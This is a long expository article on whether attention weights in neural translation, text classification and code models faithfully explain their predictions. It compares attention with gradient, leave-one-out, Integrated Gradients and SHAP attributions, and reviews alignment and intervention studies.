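# Attention weights as explanations: do heavily attended tokens drive a model's output?

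## What is an attention weight, and what counts as explaining a prediction?

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines many vectors into one by taking a weighted average. The attention weights are the weights in that average. They lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and the network computes them anew for each input. In a language model, each vector usually sits at the position of a token (a word or piece of a word), so a researcher can print a sentence with the heavily weighted words shaded. Many people have read this shading as an explanation of the output. If a classifier labels a film review negative and most of the weight falls on "dull", they conclude that "dull" caused the label. This attention-as-explanation view holds that the input parts with the highest attention weights drive the output. Whether it is correct depends on how the network uses the weights to compute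 its output and on what "explain" means.

### Attention in a translation model

The mechanism became popular through machine translation. In earlier neural translators, an encoder turned the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector one word at a time. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck, especially for long sentences. Their encoder keeps one vector per source word, and their decoder receives a new mixture of those vectors for each word of the translation.

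The encoder consists of two recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update a vector, the hidden state, at each step. One processes the source sentence from first word to last, the other from last to first. For the source word at position $j$, Bahdanau and colleagues joined the two hidden states, each with 1,000 numbers in their experiments, end to end to form the annotation $h_j$. The attention weights apply to these annotations rather than to the words themselves. The forward state depends on every word up to $j$ and the backward state on every word from $j$ onwards, so the annotation carries information about the whole sentence, though mostly about the words around $j$.

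The decoder has a hidden state of its own, $s$. To produce output word $i$, it starts from the previous state $s_{i-1}$ and compares it with every annotation:

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j) = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

Here $a$ is a small neural network with one hidden layer, and $v$, $W$ and $U$ are parameters that training sets along with all the others. Nobody supplies labels for which source word corresponds to which target word. Training only pushes the whole system towards making the correct translation more probable, and whatever scores $e_{ij}$ help with that are the scores it ends up with. A softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the weights produce the context vector $c_i$:

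$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

Suppose the three words of a source sentence have scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If, for illustration, the three annotations were the two-dimensional vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the context vector would be (0.755, 0.335). Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A weight is therefore a share relative to the other positions, and the weights sum to 1 even if none of the annotations scores well.

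The decoder computes its next state $s_i$ from $s_{i-1}$, the previous output word and $c_i$, and then uses all of these to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It repeats this for each output word. Translating a twenty-word source into twenty words therefore involves twenty sets of twenty weights, one set per output word. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted such weights as grids and took them to show which source positions mattered more for each output word.

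Text classifiers use a reduced version of attention. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly examines models that pair a bidirectional recurrent encoder with one attention step and a final layer that outputs the label. Because there is only one label, the model computes one set of weights for the entire text. When the input is a single text, there is also no decoder state to compare the annotations with, so the model either uses a learned vector instead or omits the term.

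### Self-attention and the multiplication of weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and built the transformer, a translation model in which attention alone moves information between positions. They described attention in terms of query, key and value vectors. The model compares a query with each key to compute a score, and the scores determine the weights in a sum of the values. The framework in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) makes it easy to apply the same terms to the older model, where the query is the decoder state $s_{i-1}$ and the annotations serve as both keys and values.

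In self-attention the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. The model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get that position's query, key and value. It then compares each query with the keys of all positions, its own included, and replaces the vector at that position with a weighted sum of values. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

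$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The score is now a dot product instead of the output of a small network. The model divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. In the original model $d_k$ is 64, so the divisor is 8. Without the division, dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients nearly vanish, which stalls training.

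A transformer repeats this procedure many times. Each attention layer has several heads (eight in the original model), which run the procedure in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The layer joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. For both the attention step and the feed-forward step, the model adds the step's input to its output. The next layer does the same with the result. The encoder and decoder have six layers each. Each decoder layer contains two kinds of attention: self-attention over the output words so far, and attention to the encoder's final vectors, which descends from Bahdanau's mechanism.

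A transformer with six encoder layers and eight heads per layer has 48 grids of attention weights in its encoder. Six decoder layers, each with two kinds of attention and eight heads for each kind, add another 96, for a total of 144. Even counting only the attention from decoder to source sentence, each output word has 48 sets of weights over the source, where Bahdanau's model had one. So "the attention weight of this word" is not well defined in a transformer until someone picks a layer and a head, or a way to combine them. From the second layer upwards, the weights also apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed.

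### Explanation in the narrow sense

In the dispute about attention, explaining a prediction mostly means accurately identifying the input tokens that mattered most for it. Bastings and Filippova (2020) spell out this definition in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. The user of such an explanation is typically a developer trying to understand or improve the model. A list of scores, one per token, doesn't show how "not" and "good" combine, or what the model computed between input and output. Bastings and Filippova grant that such a list explains "only in a very narrow sense". But this is the sense in which experiments can test the claim that attention explains predictions.

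In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are plausible but unfaithful. It highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for each answer, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, and they would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. If a judge were using such a system to predict whether a defendant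 will reoffend, Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

Several ways of evaluating attention do not test faithfulness. Asking people whether the highlighted words look right measures plausibility, and so does comparing the highlights with words that human annotators marked as important, since a model can rely on words no annotator would have chosen. Improvement in users' decisions is not evidence of faithfulness either, as the invented system shows.

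Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies a much larger computation, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find such an input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. This seems right, and it affects how to interpret the experiments on attention. A counterexample proves that high weights do not always mark the tokens that drive the output, but it does not establish how often they do.

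A stress test on the model itself can replace human judgement. If an explanation ranks certain tokens highest, removing them should change the prediction, and keeping only them should preserve it. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that any such ranking assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They did not endorse this assumption, which often fails in language.

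### Four measures of importance

To test whether attention identifies the influential tokens, a researcher needs another estimate of influence to compare it with. Attribution methods provide such estimates by scoring each part of an input according to its effect on a given prediction. Four of these methods recur in the literature on attention. All four keep the model's trained parameters fixed, and they differ mainly in what else they keep fixed and what they change. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's output for the class in question, often a probability, and $x_i$ is the $i$-th part of the input.

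**Gradients.** The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. For a token, $x_i$ is its embedding, the vector that represents it at the entrance of the network, and a common score is the length of the gradient:

$$g_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

The gradient is calculated with the other inputs held at their actual values. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified the method for images by comparison with a linear model, whose coefficients directly measure the importance of each pixel. Near any given image, a non-linear network behaves approximately like a linear model with the gradients as its coefficients. This approximation may fail farther from the image. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient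 is zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which the gradient measures, from saliency, which is how much the actual input contributed to the prediction. A simple estimate of saliency is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding $x_i$. When Jain and Wallace computed gradients to compare with attention, they cut the gradient off at the attention layer. This holds the attention weights fixed, so their score omits any effect a word has by changing those weights.

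**Leave-one-out.** Remove one token, run the model again, and record the difference:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } x_i)$$

The other tokens stay the same, but the model recomputes the attention weights for the shortened input. A text of $n$ tokens takes $n+1$ runs. The method is old by the field's standards but still in use. *AISA* (2026), which describes a safety assistant for highway construction, applies this formula to the probability of the predicted class. A positive score means that the word supported the prediction, and a negative score means that it counted against it.

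Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a similar measure, the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and found the negative scores informative about errors. For example, erasing "bonehead" from the strongly positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved their model's prediction. Jain and Wallace instead measured the distance between the whole output distributions before and after removal, as half the sum of the absolute differences. If the probabilities of two classes go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3. This distance has no sign, so it shows how much a word mattered but not in which direction.

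Leave-one-out fails when words are redundant. If a review says both "awful" and "terrible", and either alone would be enough for a negative label, removing one at a time changes the prediction little, so both words get scores near zero.

**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with the flat region by collecting gradients on the way to the input and not only at the input itself. One chooses a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, or all-zero embeddings for text, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

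$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In practice, one averages the gradient over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 sufficient in most cases, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. In the example with the flat region and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is how much the output rose. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so a user can check the calculation by adding up the scores.

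Integrated Gradients holds the baseline and the path fixed. Every input moves along the path at the same time, so the other tokens do not stay at their actual values. A different baseline can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy a list of desirable properties, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out the method within a class of attribution methods.

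**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. One adds feature $i$ to a subset $S$ of the other features, notes how much the output changes, and averages over all subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

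$F$ is the set of all features. The factor in front gives equal weight to every possible order of adding the features one by one. This handles the redundant review better than leave-one-out does, because "awful" gets full credit in the orders where it comes before "terrible" and none in the others, so the two words share the credit.

In each comparison, the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest must be absent, but most models cannot run on an input with missing features. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the expected output given the features in $S$. To estimate it, one usually replaces the missing features with values drawn from other data, as if the features were independent, which is a doubtful assumption for words in a sentence. Evaluating every subset also takes a lot of computation, since twenty tokens have over a million subsets. Practical versions such as Kernel SHAP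 therefore evaluate a sample of them and fit a weighted linear regression to the results.

The four methods can disagree even on a function as simple as $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$. Sundararajan and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value on this function, using a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The other two rows are calculated directly.

| Measure | What changes | What stays fixed | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
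|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | one input, by a tiny amount | the other inputs, at their actual values | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | one input, from present to absent | the other inputs, at their actual values | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | all inputs together | the baseline and the straight path from it | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP (absent = 0) | one input, added to every subset of the others | the subset at its actual values, the rest at the fill-in value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

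None of these answers is wrong. At (1, 3) the output is 1 because $x_1$ is 1, and changing $x_2$ slightly would not affect it. But without $x_2$, the output would fall to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between their answer and Shapley's "somewhat subjective".

So no attribution method can serve as ground truth for judging attention. There is also a practical problem, especially for leave-one-out and SHAP. Removing a word from a sentence, or swapping in words from elsewhere, may produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients and leave-one-out do not suffice to interpret a neural network, but they argued for using them anyway because their meaning is known. Each score measures how the output responds to a specific change in the input. An attention weight is defined only as a coefficient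 in a sum inside the network, so one has to test how closely it tracks the output's dependence on a token.

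## Why were heavily attended inputs taken to explain the output?

Researchers have read attention weights as explanations since the mechanism was introduced. Right after defining $\alpha_{ij}$, Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that it "reflects the importance of the annotation" $h_j$ in computing the decoder's next state and generating the next word. They also suggested treating the weight as the probability that output word $i$ is a translation of source word $j$. When they interpreted their plots, they made a slightly different claim, about the importance of positions in the source sentence rather than of annotations.

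### What the 2014 paper tested and what it displayed

Each of the four plots is a grid with an English sentence along one side and its French translation along the other. A brighter cell means a larger weight. Bahdanau and colleagues picked one sentence arbitrarily and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no words outside the model's vocabulary. Most of the weight lies near the diagonal, since English and French mostly follow the same word order.

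One exception is "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne" in French, with the order reversed. For "zone", the attention weight skips two words to "Area", then moves back one English word at a time for the next two French words.

Another grid shows "the man" translated as "l'homme". Choosing between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" requires knowing the noun, so an alignment that links "l'" to "the" alone would help little. The model's weight for "l'" covers both "the" and "man", and Bahdanau and colleagues took this to be how the model got the article right. They may well be right, but the grid doesn't establish it. The backward half of the encoder processes "man" before "the", so the annotation of "the" already carries information about the noun, and the decoder could have obtained that information from either annotation.

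Bahdanau and colleagues tested translation quality on 3,003 news sentences using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the one with attention scored 26.75 and the older fixed-vector design scored 17.82. On sentences without unknown words, the scores were 34.16 and 26.71. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the older design trained on sentences of up to 50 words. The older model also got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words did not.

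This is good evidence that the new architecture translates better, and it fits the suspicion that the single vector was a bottleneck. (The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the older encoder reads the sentence in one direction only.) But a system can earn a high BLEU score even if its largest weights don't mark the words that drive the output. Testing whether they do would require changing the weights or the source words and seeing how the translation changes, and the paper contains no such experiment. Bahdanau and colleagues also didn't score their alignments against human-made ones, as later researchers did. They judged that the alignments "agree well with our intuition", which is a finding about plausibility, and that was reasonable for a paper about building a better translator.

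### The argument in four premises

The paper has no explicit argument from weights to explanations, but one can reconstruct the argument that its readers seem to have relied on:

1. The source sentence reaches the decoder only through the weighted sum.
2. An attention weight measures how much its annotation contributes to that sum.
3. An annotation stands for the token at its position.
4. Whatever contributes most to the sum determines the output.

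If all four are true, the most heavily attended tokens drive the output. None of them is silly.

The equations come close to guaranteeing that the source affects the output only through the weighted sum. At each step, the decoder takes new information from the annotations only through the context vector. But an appendix gives the decoder's starting state as $s_0 = \tanh(W_s \overleftarrow{h}_1)$, where $\overleftarrow{h}_1$ is the backward network's state at the first word, after it has processed the whole sentence. The decoder thus begins with a summary of the source that no attention weight has scaled. Its state also retains information from earlier context vectors, so the weights for one output word do not cover everything the source contributes to that word. These qualifications don't apply to text classifiers of the kind Jain and Wallace studied when the input is a single text, since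 their output layer receives only the weighted sum.

In the sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$, doubling a weight doubles what its annotation adds to the context vector, and a weight of zero removes the annotation altogether. A long vector with a small weight can add more than a short vector with a large one, but Bahdanau's model limits how much. Its recurrent networks keep every entry of an annotation between −1 and 1, so an annotation cannot shift any entry of the context vector by more than its weight. A large weight does not guarantee a large contribution, however, because the annotation itself may be close to zero.

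Each annotation could be taken to stand for the token at its position. Bahdanau and colleagues pointed out that recurrent networks represent recent inputs better than distant ones, so each annotation concentrates on the words around its position. The grids support this, since the weight for "zone" falls on "Area", which we would not expect if the annotations were interchangeable mixtures of the whole sentence.

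Still, the paper qualifies this premise more than the others, since Bahdanau and colleagues designed each annotation to carry information about the whole sentence. A high weight at "Area" means that the decoder drew heavily on a vector that mostly represents "Area" and its neighbours. The weight alone does not show how much of the useful information came from "Area" itself.

The best argument for treating heavily attended inputs as causes of the output comes from training. Any weight on a useless annotation is taken from a useful one, so one would expect training to shift weight towards the annotations that help.

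For a classifier with a linear output layer, one can be more exact. Write $\theta$ for the layer's parameters for one label. The score for that label, before the final function that turns scores into probabilities, is

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

Each position adds its weight times $\theta \cdot h_t$ to the score. Ranking positions by weight would be the same as ranking them by contribution if these dot products were all positive and about equal, but nothing in the architecture makes them so. A dot product can be zero or negative, in which case a heavily weighted position adds nothing to the label's score or lowers it. In a translator, the weights are even less closely tied to the output, because the decoder combines the context vector with its own state and the previous word. The French words generated so far may sometimes be enough to predict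 the next one, whatever the context vector contains.

### From translation to classification

Jain and Wallace had the impression that work on machine translation did not usually stress interpretability, but that claims that attention made models interpretable were common elsewhere in language processing. They listed six papers from 2015 to 2018 as examples and admitted that one of them had made a similar claim himself. They summed up the prevailing opinion with a quotation from Li and colleagues, who had called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". As far as Jain and Wallace knew, nobody had formally evaluated the assumption behind these claims.

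In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) explained that attention layers explicitly weight the input representations, so people assume that the weights identify which inputs were important to the output. A classifier's single set of weights is also easy to display by shading the words of the text. However, the shading is harder to check in classification than in translation, where anyone who knows English and French can see that "zone" belongs with "Area". A film review has no second text to compare the shading with, so a reader can only judge whether the shaded words look like sensible reasons for the label.

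Researchers continued to treat attention weights as explanations after the first criticisms. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) knew of Jain and Wallace's results and set out to establish when attention is interpretable, yet the abstract of their paper, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, opens by stating as fact that the attention layer gives insight into the model's reasoning. *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (2020) describes attention weights as a popular way to find the information that matters for a model's decisions, usually through a heat map for each document. Its own method also starts from attention weights, and combines them across a training corpus to find the keywords that matter for each label.

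### From text to programs

Models of source code adopted both attention and the view that heavily attended inputs explain the output. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained a network on about 14 million Java methods to predict a method's name from its body. A parser first turns the method into a syntax tree, whose leaves are tokens such as variable names and whose inner nodes are constructs such as loops and assignments. The network's inputs are paths through this tree rather than a sequence of tokens. Each path runs from one leaf up to a common ancestor and down to another leaf. For "x = 7;", one path connects "x" to "7" through the assignment.

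The network turns each path, together with the tokens at its two ends, into a vector. It takes the dot product of each vector with a single learned attention vector, converts these scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum to get one vector $v$ for the whole method. The prediction depends only on $v$. Alon and colleagues said that one can visualise the weights to understand each path's relative importance, which makes the model "partially interpretable". A summary of *code2vec* (2019) on a co-author's website makes the stronger claim that the top-weighted paths reveal what patterns "drive each prediction".

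One of Alon and colleagues' examples is a method that loops over a field called "elements" and returns true if it finds a given target. The model correctly names it "contains". The largest weight, 0.23, belongs to the path from "elements" through the loop and the if-statement to "true", and the next three weights are 0.14, 0.09 and 0.07. They observed that the top path captures the method's main functionality, so it understandably received the most attention. As with the translation grids, this shows that the weights look reasonable. The four displayed paths account for only 0.53 of the total weight, and the other 0.47 is spread over paths that aren't shown.

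Unlike Bahdanau and colleagues, they did change the weights of a trained model, although they did so to compare designs. At prediction time they gave all the weight to the single most attended path. The F1 score, which measures how well the words in the predicted names match those in the real ones, fell from 58.4 to 49.1. A separate model trained with equal weights for all paths scored 49.4. The most attended path alone is therefore quite informative, but the model also relies on the others. It is harder to judge how much the attention ranking matters, because they did not test a randomly chosen path, and the test-set average does not show how many individual predictions changed.

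Code2vec suits the argument better than the translator does, because its prediction depends on the input only through the weighted sum, and because it computes each path's vector separately, so information from one path does not spread into the vector of another. But its weights apply to paths rather than tokens. A path involves two tokens and the structure between them, and the same token can lie at the end of many paths. *Towards Generation of Visual Attention Map for Source Code* (2019) proposes a way to convert the path weights into a map over the program text, so that they can be compared with where people look when they read code. According to the paper, a higher attention value in code2vec means that a path contains important information for telling function names apart, and hence that its vector greatly affects $v$. The effect on $v$ follows from the arithmetic, but the arithmetic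 does not show that the path is important for the name.

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *WheaCha*, applied the same reasoning to four code models, including code2vec and the transformer CodeBERT. Citing Bahdanau's paper, they described attention as a mechanism that makes models pay greater attention to certain parts of the input, and concluded that heavily attended features "can be deemed as an explanation naturally". They made this inference in one sentence, without explaining why a large weight would mean that a feature caused the output. But they used it as a reason to include attention in a comparison of explanation methods, and measured how often each method's top features covered the parts of a program that a model had used.

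### A recent case

Researchers still apply this interpretation to large language models. In *TypePilot*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025) used language models to generate safer code in the programming language Scala. In an appendix, they called the analysis of attention weights a "well-established method" for understanding encoder models and wrote that visualising the weights gives insight into which input tokens most influenced each output token.

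A transformer has many sets of attention weights, so they had to choose which to use. They averaged the weights over the heads of the last layer, because researchers generally believe that this layer influences the next token most directly. They set the weights on the first two tokens to zero, because these are special tokens that start the generation process, and also zeroed all weights within half a standard deviation of the mean. Finally, they took cube roots to make small weights visible, which considerably shrinks the ratios between weights. For example, 0.125 is 125 times as large as 0.001, but its cube root, 0.5, is only five times as large as 0.1, the cube root of 0.001.

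The TypePilot paper compared three prompts for writing a function that returns a redirect URL: a plain request, a request that also asks for safe code, and the final TypePilot prompt. It reported that the safety-related words in the second prompt influenced the model's explanatory text but seemed to have little effect on the code. With the TypePilot prompt, the listed vulnerabilities appeared to have a stronger influence on the tokens that followed. The main text summarizes this as TypePilot placing greater emphasis on key safety terms during code generation.

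Sternfeld and colleagues called these insights preliminary, and their main results come from checking the generated code by hand, so little depends on the appendix. But the appendix is weak evidence of influence. The TypePilot prompt contains a long list of vulnerabilities, so the weights have more safety-related words to fall on. The four premises are also at their weakest in the last layer of a large transformer, where the vectors have already been mixed in every earlier layer. The model also adds the attention step's input to its output there, so information can bypass the weights. A direct test would have been to delete the listed vulnerabilities from the prompt one at a time and see whether the code changed.

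## In translation, does attention point to the source words the output depends on?

Bahdanau and colleagues judged their grids by whether the bright cells joined French words to their English counterparts. This tests alignment, meaning which source word an output word translates. Whether attention explains the output is a different question, because it depends on which source words the model used when it chose the output word.

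These answers can differ because a model may rely on a source word that the output word does not translate. To choose the ending of a German verb, for example, a translator from English needs the subject as well as the verb. The model may also rely on what it has already written. After "ladies and", the word "gentlemen" is very likely whatever the source sentence contains. In such cases, attention that accurately showed what the model used would not match a human alignment, and would look like a mistake to a bilingual reader.

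### Agreement with word alignments

Researchers usually measure agreement with the alignment error rate (AER), which Och and Ney introduced in 2000. Human annotators link the words of a sentence pair and mark each link as sure or merely possible. Let $S$ be the set of sure links, $P$ the set of all links the annotators accept (so $P$ includes $S$), and $A$ the links under test. Then

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

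Zero is a perfect score. To get $A$ from attention, one links each output word to the source word with the largest weight.

Suppose annotators align the German "wir wollen anfangen" with its translation "we want to begin". They are sure of we–wir, want–wollen and begin–anfangen, and accept to–anfangen as possible. If attention gets the three sure links right but links "to" to "wollen", then $A$ has four links, three of which are in both $S$ and $P$. The AER is $1 - 6/7$, or 14%. If attention also links "begin" to "wollen" instead of "anfangen", the AER rises to $1 - 4/7$, or 43%. The formula doesn't take the model's computation into account, so it counts the link from "to" to "wollen" as an error even if the model wrote "to" because "wollen" calls for an infinitive.

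The scores also depend on the set-up. GIZA++, a statistical word aligner that predates neural translation, has an AER of 31% in one of the studies below and 17.8% in another, on the same 508 German–English sentence pairs. Comparisons within a study are therefore safer than comparisons across studies.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with alignments from fast-align, a statistical aligner, rather than with human alignments. They ran fast-align on source sentences and recurrent models' own translations in six translation directions, then counted how often the most attended source word was the one fast-align had chosen. The match was between 72.5% and 78.0% for five directions, but 14.9% for German to English. In the example they plotted, all the alignment points appeared to be off by one position.

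The German–English system nevertheless translated well, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. They called the result an outlier, though they had seen similarly large divergences under other data conditions. The result is at least possible, because a decoder can get the information it needs about a word from a neighbouring word's annotation, and training does not penalise this. A reader using that model's heat maps to match output words to source words would have picked the wrong source word most of the time.

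Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared attention with human word alignments and broke the results down by part of speech. They trained two recurrent German-to-English models on 4.2 million sentence pairs. In one of them, the decoder also receives the attention result from the previous step. That model had an alignment error rate (AER) of 37%, compared with 60% for the model without this feedback and 31% for the word aligner GIZA++. It also translated better, scoring 27.18 BLEU against 23.85 on the sentences with human alignments.

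Better alignment did not always go with better translation. On average, 54% of the attention weight fell on the aligned source words. The share was 73% for numbers, 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles such as "off" and "up". Yet the better model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, and for verbs, alignment quality correlated only weakly with prediction quality. When the model produced a verb, the weight outside the aligned words went largely to adverbs (16%), punctuation (14%), and auxiliaries, objects and subjects (9% each).

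Ghader and Monz concluded that attention to these other words is necessary for translating verbs. Their data fit this conclusion, since subjects and auxiliaries do constrain a verb. But the data do not establish it, because verbs may be easier to guess from the English words already written. Punctuation received the largest share of the non-aligned weight for nouns (16%) and conjunctions (28%), and it is hard to see what a comma contributes to the choice of a noun.

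Concentrated attention tends to agree better with alignments. Ghader and Monz found this for nouns, and *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) reports the same tendency when comparing attention with statistical alignments. Neither result is evidence about whether the model used the attended words.

### The right step for alignment is the wrong step for explanation

Several researchers had found that attention in transformers aligns words poorly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, argued that this earlier work read the weights one step too early. When the decoder is choosing "begin" after "to", for example, its latest input is "to". It receives "begin" as input at the next step, and only then can its query be based on that word. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore linked each target word to the source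 word with the largest weight one step later, averaging over heads. They chose the layer for which the models for the two translation directions agreed best.

The table gives the AER in per cent for three language pairs, after combining the alignments from both translation directions.

| Source of the links | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention at the step that outputs the word | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
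| Attention one step later | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| Masking source words one at a time | 34.4 | 23.1 | 35.6 |
| fast-align | 25.7 | 12.1 | 31.8 |
| GIZA++ | 17.8 | 6.1 | 26.0 |

Reading the attention one step later makes an ordinary transformer about as good an aligner as GIZA++, but the result depends heavily on the layer. For German to English, the AER was 20.9% in the third of six decoder layers and 81.5% in the last, before the alignments from the two translation directions were combined. Chen and colleagues also trained small networks to recover words from the decoder's hidden states. The networks identified the word just written more than 98% of the time in every layer, but the next word at most 83.5% of the time. This fits the researchers' view that a hidden state, especially in the lower layers, represents the word just written better than the next one.

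This is convincing evidence about alignment, but attention at the later step cannot explain why the decoder wrote "begin", because the word had already been written by then. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) made a similar objection in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*. Weights read this way show how closely the decoder's representation of its input word resembles that of a source word, and they lose explanatory power about the output. The weights that could have influenced "begin" are those from the earlier step, which align worse.

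Masking, a close relative of leave-one-out, measures the output's dependence on a source word more directly than attention does. Yet in the table it aligns worse than attention from either step, for all three language pairs. Either the most influential words are often not the translations, or masking is a noisy measure of influence, and probably both are true to some extent. In either case, a low AER can't serve as evidence of faithfulness.

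### Changing the weights and watching the word

Testing dependence requires an intervention. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) trained a recurrent German-to-English model with a single set of attention weights per output word. They then replaced the weights for one output word at a time and checked whether the model still chose the same word. They restored the original weights before moving on, so no change could affect later words.

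Three of their replacements count as counterfactual attention, because the most attended word no longer stands out. They shuffled the weights so that a different source word had the largest weight, made all weights equal, or removed the largest weight. They also tried keeping only the largest weight, and setting every weight to zero. The table shows how many output words stayed the same, separately for function words ("the", "is", "of", plus punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker) and content words.

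| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, with a different word on top | 33% | 6% |
| Make all weights equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest weight | 52% | 15% |
| Unchanged under at least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Keep only the largest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Set all weights to zero | 9% | 0% |

Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. With function words making up 68% of the output, about 53% of all output words stayed the same under at least one contradictory set of attention weights. They tried only three kinds of replacement, so the share of words for which such a set exists must be at least that high.

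For content words, though, the same table supports attention fairly well. Removing the largest weight changed 85% of them, and keeping only the largest weight preserved 83%, so the annotation with the most weight was usually both necessary and nearly sufficient. The content words that stayed the same when the largest weight was removed look like ones an English speaker could guess from the preceding words. "Bit" stayed the same in 88% of its occurrences, "course" in 87% and "thank" in 83%.

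Function words are different, and Moradi and colleagues attributed their survival when the weights were changed to the English text written so far, which does more than the source to determine a function word. The model still depends on the source for these words, since only commas survived when all weights were set to zero, though this test may exaggerate the dependence because the decoder never received an all-zero context vector in training. The end-of-sentence marker survived contradictory weights in 94% of cases, so the attention at that point would be little help in finding out why a translation broke off early.

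The test has two limits. It detects only whether the top-ranked word changes, so a word whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.4 could still count as unchanged. Also, moving weight away from a position does not remove the source word from the model. In the paper's main example, the model translates "verfügbar" as "accessible" with most of the weight on "verfügbar", and still does so after the weight on that word drops to zero and "alle" gets the most. But "alle" comes just before "verfügbar", so its annotation also carries information about that word, and the output may have depended on "verfügbar" both times. The two heat maps therefore may not be conflicting explanations, as Moradi and colleagues took them to be. The example does refute the assumption that the weight at a position measures how much the model uses the word there.

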